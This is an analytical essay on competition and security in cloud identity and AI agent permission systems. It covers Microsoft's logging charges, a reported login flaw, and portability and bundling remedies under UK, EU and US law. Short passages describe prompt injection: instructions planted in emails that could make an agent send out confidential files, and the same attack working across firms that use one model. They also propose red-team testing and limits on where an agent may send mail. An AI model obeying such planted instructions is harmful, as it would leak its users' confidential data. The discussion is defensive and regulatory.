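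Using several suppliers can increase downtime. Maria's expense agent needs Microsoft for the receipt and AWS for the ledger. If each is down for nine hours a year at different times, the agent can't work for 18 hours. A second supplier reduces downtime only if it can take over the first one's job. The example firm could keep a spare identity provider, but it would have to keep the accounts and rules the same on both. An attacker would also have two providers to try. If each has a 2% yearly chance of a breach and can open all the firm's systems, the firm's yearly risk is almost 4%.

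The firm also has to decide what its agents do when a permission check doesn't respond. If they stop, an outage at the provider also halts the work they do for the firm. If they carry on, they run without controls while nobody can see what they are doing. The invoice agent should probably stop, since most suppliers can wait a day for their money. An agent that schedules hospital staff may need a person ready to take over.

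### Microsoft's charge for detailed logs

The State Department discovered the 2023 breach because it had paid for a more expensive Microsoft license. That license included a log of who had opened which emails, and the department's security team had written an alert for unusual activity in it. Customers on cheaper plans couldn't see this log.

The Commerce Department didn't have the detailed log at the time of the breach. Microsoft switched it on afterward but couldn't supply earlier entries because it hadn't collected them, so the department couldn't fully assess what the hackers had done. British victims also lacked the log, which made it harder for the UK's cybersecurity agency to check Microsoft's account of the attack.

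The charge for logs resembles the surcharge for single sign-on, except that one customer's log can also protect others. The State Department's report led Microsoft to 21 more affected organizations, none of which had paid for the log behind that report.

Suppose an attacker enters 22 organizations, and each one that has the log has a 10% chance of noticing:

```
one organization has the log:   10% chance that someone notices
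all 22 have the log:            1 - 0.9^22  =  90%
```

Each organization considers only its own 10% when deciding whether to pay, so too few buy the log. The 90% figure is probably too high, because many organizations don't read their logs and those that do may all miss the same thing. The basic argument still holds and is a good reason for a provider to include security logs in every plan.

Microsoft announced in July 2023, about a week after disclosing the breach, that it would give customers on standard plans more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board later wrote that cloud providers should stop charging extra for such logs. Microsoft could evidently afford to include the logs in standard plans, but it did so only after a serious breach and public criticism. It had been under less pressure to act earlier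 because few customers were ready to leave.

### The login flaw that ProPublica reported

ProPublica's 2024 investigation concerned a different Microsoft login product, which connected companies' own login servers to cloud services. Andrew Harris, who then worked at Microsoft, found that an intruder who controlled such a server could pose as almost any employee in the cloud. He said he pressed colleagues for years to deal with the problem.

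Harris proposed that customers turn off seamless single sign-on until Microsoft had a lasting fix. Some employees would have had to log in twice. According to Harris, managers feared that publicizing the weakness would endanger a large government contract, and that less convenient logins would hurt Microsoft in competing with Okta. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attacks, which were discovered in 2020. They had first entered many victims' networks through software from another company, SolarWinds.

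Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry's view. The company had earlier reasoned that an attacker would already need control of the customer's server to exploit the flaw. This is a fair point about urgency but a weak reason not to warn customers, because the flaw let an intruder get from that server into the cloud. ProPublica relied heavily on Harris for its account of the managers' motives, though it reported that Microsoft hadn't disputed its findings.

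If Harris is right, competition contributed to the problem. A monopolist could have asked customers to log in twice without worrying about losing them to Okta. Customers notice an extra login immediately but can't see a security flaw, so companies that compete for them may put convenience first. More competitors would make identity products safer only if customers could also compare the products' security.

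### What agents change

Each new agent adds to the credentials that someone can steal. Short-lived tokens reduce the danger. If Drift's attacker had stolen only access tokens that expired after five minutes, most would have expired before use. But the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent that works overnight may need something similar, so its supplier would have to guard a store of long-lasting credentials.

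Agents can also quickly turn a provider's mistake into many wrong actions. Suppose each of the 100 firms has 300 agents, and each agent makes a change every ten seconds. If the provider sends out a faulty access rule and withdraws it ten minutes later, the agents could make 1.8 million changes in that time. If the firms were split evenly among ten providers and only one made the mistake, the number would be 180,000. Withdrawing the rule doesn't undo the changes, so the ability to stop every agent at once helps less than it would with slower human staff.

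Separate identity providers also offer little protection if all the agents run on the same AI model. A planted instruction that works on the model at one firm may well work at the others. Narrow permissions would limit what the attacker gained at each firm, but the same attack could still succeed at many of them.

A newer problem arises when one company supplies the model, its permissions and the log. Suppose a Microsoft agent at the example firm sends a confidential file to the wrong customer. The model may have misunderstood the request, Microsoft's permission check may have failed, or the firm may have written a careless rule. Microsoft would be responsible for the first two faults, but it would also keep the log that the firm needs to find out which of the three occurred.

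This can cause trouble even if Microsoft hides nothing. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation for the theft of its signing key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024. Microsoft told the government's Cyber Safety Review Board that the errors were "not material", and the board disagreed. Customers had meanwhile relied on the explanation to judge their own risk. The board could keep asking questions until Microsoft corrected the explanation, but a firm with 2,000 employees probably couldn't.

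The cause of an everyday mistake, such as an agent picking the wrong folder, is probably quickest to find when one company supplies the whole system. That company can connect the model's reasoning, the permission check and the final action in one record, while a firm with three suppliers may have to match three sets of account numbers. A single supplier also knows its own system best.

The firm would be safer in serious incidents if it had a copy of the log that the supplier can't change. Such a copy would be cheap to store, but it would lack any details the supplier didn't record or disclose. In 2023, the logs Microsoft gave customers didn't show how the tokens were related, which made the tokens hard to trace.

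The firm can check the invoice agent's work better than that of an agent that works entirely inside Microsoft 365, because two companies record it. Microsoft logs what the agent read in the mailbox, and AWS logs the payment it drafted in the ledger. If a payment in the AWS log has no matching entry in Microsoft's log, the firm knows that something is missing.

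## Rules that could keep both the controls and competition

The example firm can copy its logs without anyone's permission. But it can't make AWS explain exactly how it interprets an access rule, or make Microsoft lower the price of a package for customers who don't want its agent controls. That takes a law, a regulator or a very large customer. Most of the possible remedies also have a security cost:

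| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Possible security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Portable access rules and logs | Switching costs | A converted rule may be too loose, and a stolen export shows who can do what |
| Equal access for outside identity providers and agents | Refusals that raise competitors' costs | More companies hold credentials that someone can steal |
| Separate prices for bundled controls | Bundling | Some firms save the money and go without |
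| Basic audit logs at no extra charge | Surcharges for safety features | Little, if the supplier protects the logs |
| A required second route | Dependence on one network or issuer | Attackers have a second way in |
| Shared registries of agents | Approved lists that one company keeps | Many services trust a fraudster who gets listed |
| Government purchasing conditions | Fixed costs and lock-in | An agency may accept a weaker product to avoid depending on one supplier |

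### Making rules and logs portable

A duty to export access rules would help the example firm less than one might expect. A well-documented export might save engineers from writing the rules again, but they would still have to do $450,000 worth of checking.

To reduce that, the old supplier could also provide test cases, which are sample requests paired with the correct decisions. For example, the new system should allow a $180 expense from an agent acting for a current employee but refuse the same expense from an agent acting for someone who has left. The second case matters more for security, because approving that expense would show that a rule had become too loose. If test cases halved the checking, the move would cost $225,000.

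Phone numbers show the benefit and the danger of portability. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its margins on business toll-free contracts as the date approached when US customers could take those numbers to a competitor. But criminals later learned to impersonate a customer, move the customer's number to their own phone and receive the customer's login codes. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring carriers to check a customer's identity securely before moving a number. Similarly, a supplier could ask two administrators to approve an export of access rules.

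### Separate prices and free logs

In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and the one without the player sold fewer than 2,000 copies in its first months. In a 2025 settlement, by contrast, Microsoft agreed to charge €1 to €8 less per user per month for office suites without Teams.

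The size of the discount matters. In the earlier bundling example, an independent control was worth $12 to the firm and cost $5, while Microsoft's was worth $8 and cost $3 to provide. If the firm could give up Microsoft's control for a discount of d dollars, it would compare:

```
keep Microsoft's control:         8
buy the independent one instead:  12 - 5 + d
```

Any discount above $1 would lead the firm to choose the independent control. The best discount would be $3, the amount Microsoft saves by not supplying its control. With a $6 discount, the firm would switch even to an independent control that was no better than Microsoft's and cost $2 more to provide. A regulator would therefore need to know Microsoft's costs, which Microsoft would have reason to understate.

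A firm that thinks controls are worth only $2 would take the $3 discount and run its agents without them. To prevent this, a regulator could require every plan to include the basics, such as a separate identity for each agent, an audit log and a way to switch the agent off. Only the more advanced controls would then need a separate price.

Including logs needn't cost suppliers much. At ordinary cloud storage prices, keeping the example firm's 110 gigabytes for a year costs about $30. Suppliers could still charge for search tools, which cost more.

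### Access for outside providers and agents

An equal-access rule would give competitors the same technical connections that a supplier's own products use. The European Commission imposed a remedy of this kind in 2004, when it ordered Microsoft to give makers of competing server software the information they needed to work with Windows. EconoTimes reported that Google cited that remedy as a precedent for acting promptly against Microsoft.

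The remedy worked, but very slowly. Microsoft supplied the information late and at prices the Commission considered unreasonable, which led to more than €1.1 billion in further fines. The open-source project Samba got the documents in December 2007 and released a full substitute for an Active Directory server five years later. By then, companies were already moving their logins to the cloud. If a rule for agents made in 2027 took as long to work, a competing product would arrive in about 2035.

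Equal access can also carry a security risk. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission that other companies' security software would get the same access to Windows as its own. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, whose software ran deep inside Windows, crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft told the Wall Street Journal that the promise kept it from closing that part of Windows to outsiders. But the promise only required equal access, so Microsoft could have moved its own security software out too. After the crash, it began building a way for security software to run outside that part of Windows.

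Regulators could require a second route for agent credentials, much as the US debit card rule requires at least two unaffiliated networks on each card. A large website that accepts agent credentials from one issuer would have to accept another's as well. The rule would also have to ban large issuers from penalizing websites for using the second issuer, as Visa allegedly did to merchants that used rival debit networks. Fraudsters would apply to whichever issuer checked less carefully, so both would have to meet the same standard. Websites would also need the right to block an issuer whose agents caused too much fraud.

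The UK's open banking system shows how a shared registry can work. Since 2018 the nine largest banks have had to let authorized outside apps see a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. A regulator authorizes the apps, and banks can check them in a shared directory, so a bank can't keep a competitor out of it. By mid-2025 the system had about 15 million users. The last of the nine banks didn't finish carrying out the Competition and Markets Authority's 2017 order until 2024.

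Open banking also made some access safer, because many apps had previously asked customers for their bank passwords. A registry of agents could help in the same way if it gave firms an alternative to sharing an employee's login. The registry would have to remove a dangerous agent within minutes and give honest operators a quick way to appeal.

### Governments as customers

A government can ask for these things in its own contracts without passing a law. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reports that smaller cloud providers see public purchasing as a barrier, and that some say contracts weren't fairly put out to tender. *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in* (McCluggage, 2026) calls for a CMA roadmap to prevent lock-in in public cloud purchasing. The CMA is already advising the government on how its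 buying could support competition.

An agency could test a supplier's promises before signing. For example, it could ask each bidder to move 20 access rules into a competitor's product and run the test cases there. At two hours per rule and $100 an hour, that would cost $4,000 per bidder. Agencies should all set the same conditions, because a small supplier can't afford to meet dozens of different sets. A lower security standard for small suppliers would be a mistake, since the Drift case showed how much damage a small supplier's breach can do.

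### The UK's voluntary approach to cloud

In July 2025, the CMA's market investigation recommended that it consider prioritizing strategic market status cases on AWS's and Microsoft's cloud services. On 31 March 2026, the CMA announced that it wouldn't open them for now. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that both companies had offered to change their data transfer fees and improve how well their clouds work together. But Microsoft had made no material progress on how it licenses software to competing clouds, so the CMA expected a case on Microsoft's business software to do more good sooner.

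The changes that AWS and Microsoft had made or promised included:

| Area | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer for customers who leave | 180 days, up from 90 | 180 days, up from 60 |
| Transfers between clouds that a customer uses together | At cost, with a free tier on direct links | At cost |
| Direct links to other large clouds | Google soon, Microsoft in the summer | AWS by summer, Google by early 2027 |
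| Requests for better connections | Existing process | New process within six months |
| Identity and access | A tool that drafts AWS rules, and a way to use AWS identities with outside services | No specific entry |

The changes to transfer fees are valuable to a company with huge databases, but they barely reduce the cost of moving agent controls. At AWS's usual list price of about nine cents a gigabyte, sending out a year of the example firm's logs would cost around $10, while moving its access rules would still cost $600,000.

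AWS lets customers use its identities with outside services, so an agent running on AWS can prove its identity to those services. This should help firms that use several suppliers. Microsoft's migration agent focuses on moving applications from a customer's own computers to the cloud, but the CMA expects such tools to help customers switch cloud providers later.

Tech Policy Press describes the commitments as non-binding. But both companies agreed to put the fee changes into UK customers' contracts, so customers should be able to enforce those changes. Customers have no similar right to a better connection between two clouds' permission systems. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, said he expected no real impact from voluntary arrangements. Civo competes with both companies, but the CMA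 also said it was not yet clear how well the changes would work.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the October review, both companies had dropped the fees for leaving and started linking their data centers to competitors', beginning with Google's. The CMA said they should now make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. That would help with agents much more than cheaper data transfers would. The CMA has since asked developers for evidence on this and plans another update in spring 2027. It could still open a full cloud case.

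### Possible rules for Microsoft's business software

If the CMA designates Microsoft, it will have to consult on each rule before imposing it. EconoTimes reported that the CMA's roadmap covers cloud licensing, connections with other products, AI features in office software, communications apps and security software. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) reports that the CMA may also act on bundling and make it easier for developers to connect their products.

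The UK's 2024 digital markets law lets the CMA stop a designated company from favoring its own products, restricting connections with other companies' products, or pushing customers to take its other products. The fine for a breach can reach 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. The CMA could require Microsoft to discount packages without Agent 365, or to give competing agents the same access to mail that Copilot has. It hasn't proposed either.

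Rules of this kind could replace promises the CMA can't enforce, such as the EU commitments on Teams that Microsoft has voluntarily extended to UK customers.

### EU rules on switching and gatekeepers

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. It lets a cloud customer leave with no more than two months' notice and take its data. From 12 January 2027, it also bans charges for switching. The law's introductory text lists access-rights settings among the digital assets a customer may take. According to the CMA, AWS has published the formats in which customers can export data from its more than 200 services.

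But the Data Act doesn't require AWS to rewrite the example firm's rules for another cloud. For basic computing services, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get similar results elsewhere. For other services, it must provide open interfaces and export data in a common format. The firm gets its 3,000 rules in a readable file but still has to check how they would work on the new cloud.

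The Digital Markets Act sets stricter rules for companies it calls gatekeepers. On 18 November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. It designated both on 8 December 2026, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission found that customers depend heavily on the two clouds and that proprietary technical features make switching difficult. The companies have six months to comply.

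One DMA rule stops a gatekeeper from forcing businesses to use its identification service in the products they offer through its platform. A software company that runs its product on AWS could therefore insist on using Okta for its customers' logins. But the rule probably wouldn't let the company replace the permission system that protects its data on AWS. The DMA's strongest duties to connect with competitors cover operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging apps, so they fit cloud permissions poorly.

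The Commission opened a third investigation in November 2025 to find out whether the DMA's rules suit cloud services. It is still considering additional rules, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*.

The UK and EU actions cover different parts of the example firm's systems. The EU designation applies to AWS, which hosts the ledger, but apparently not to Microsoft 365, which holds the mail. The UK's proposed designation would cover Microsoft 365 but not AWS. How far the EU's rules for Azure apply to Entra ID will matter a lot to Okta.

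### What US law requires

No US federal law seems to require a common identity for agents or make cloud companies accept outside access controls. NIST is working on agent identity, but companies can ignore its guidance. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when buying AI, for instance by asking for portable data and clear prices. That could influence suppliers, but it binds only the agencies.

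A stricter rule in health care bars makers of certified health-record software from unreasonably blocking the exchange of patients' data, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They may still refuse an exchange for security reasons if the refusal directly protects the data, addresses a specific risk and is applied consistently to everyone. The rule may help agents that read health records, but it doesn't help agents that do unrelated work such as paying invoices.

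### Testing a security reason

Competition laws elsewhere include similar tests. The DMA lets a gatekeeper limit access to its operating system if the limit is strictly necessary for security, proportionate and properly justified. Under the UK law, a designated company can defend conduct that breaks a rule if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and couldn't be achieved without that conduct. The conduct must also be proportionate and leave effective competition in place.

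The burden of proof also matters. In a US antitrust case, the challenger usually has to show that a less restrictive measure would work. Epic couldn't show this when it challenged Apple's control of iPhone apps, and in 2023 an appeals court accepted Apple's security argument. The DMA puts more of the burden on the gatekeeper.

Suppose the owner of an office suite lets its own agent send email but blocks a competitor's agent from doing so. The example firm wants to use the competitor's agent to answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The suite owner says an attacker could trick that agent into sending out confidential files.

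The danger is real, because emails can contain planted instructions. But the suite owner's agent reads the same emails, so the owner would have to show that the competitor's agent is more dangerous. An independent laboratory could run 1,000 attacks on each agent and allow email only if fewer than ten succeeded:

| Successful attacks on the owner's agent | On the competitor's agent | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
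| 6 | 8 | Both agents may send email |
| 6 | 80 | The owner may refuse the competitor until its agent improves |
| 40 | 8 | The owner has to restrict its own agent, not the competitor's |

If the owner ran the tests itself, it could choose attacks that its own agent had learned to resist.

Even if the competitor's agent failed, the owner should consider restrictions short of a complete ban. The owner could let the agent draft replies for an employee to send, or let it send replies without attachments and only to suppliers already in the firm's records. Ali and colleagues' gateway used a similar limit on recipients. These limits wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a real supplier's mailbox, so the firm might still want a person to approve sensitive replies.

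UK regulators adopted a milder measure of this kind for open banking. Customers at first had to log in to their bank every 90 days to keep an outside app connected, and many didn't bother. In 2022 the rules changed to let them confirm their consent in the app instead.

A ban could also make the firm less safe. An employee who wants the competitor's agent might run it in a browser already logged in to the mailbox, where it could do anything the employee can. The suite owner would then find it harder to tell the agent's actions from the employee's than if it had given the agent a narrow permission.

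The suite owner has some legitimate reasons to treat outsiders differently. It can inspect its own agent's code and fix it overnight, so it could fairly ask a competitor for an audit and an emergency contact. It should also be able to block any agent immediately during an attack, as long as it explains why soon afterwards and restores access once the danger is over. The example firm should have more say over an agent whose mistakes would hurt only that firm than over one that could send spam to thousands of other customers.

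This case is invented. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft says all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The CMA may be able to check that claim, because it is examining how well competing AI products can connect to Microsoft's business software.

### Rules that come too early or cost too much

A rule that names a particular technology can become outdated before anyone has to follow it. The Model Context Protocol has already replaced one of its methods for registering applications, so a law requiring the old one would have held developers back. A safer rule would specify what customers must be able to do, such as move their access rules and confirm that those rules still produce the same decisions.

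Definitions can go out of date too. An anonymous provider of AI services told the CMA that the regulator's description of Microsoft's AI products should apply whether people use them in Word, in the Copilot app or without a screen. An agent that processes invoices overnight has no screen, so a rule about buttons in Word wouldn't cover it.

Waiting would also make the rules more expensive to move and harder to standardize. If the example firm adds 100 agents a year, with ten rules each, it will have 6,000 different rules in three years instead of 3,000. Moving them would cost $1.2 million, and any common standard would have to accommodate more old rules.

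Complying with such rules could favor large suppliers, as it may have done under the GDPR. The DMA and the UK's SMS rules largely avoid this problem because they apply only to designated companies. But the Data Act's switching rules also apply to smaller cloud suppliers, including most startups that sell agent controls as an online service. Easy switching can still help a startup win customers, because a firm takes less risk in trying an unfamiliar supplier's product if it can easily leave.
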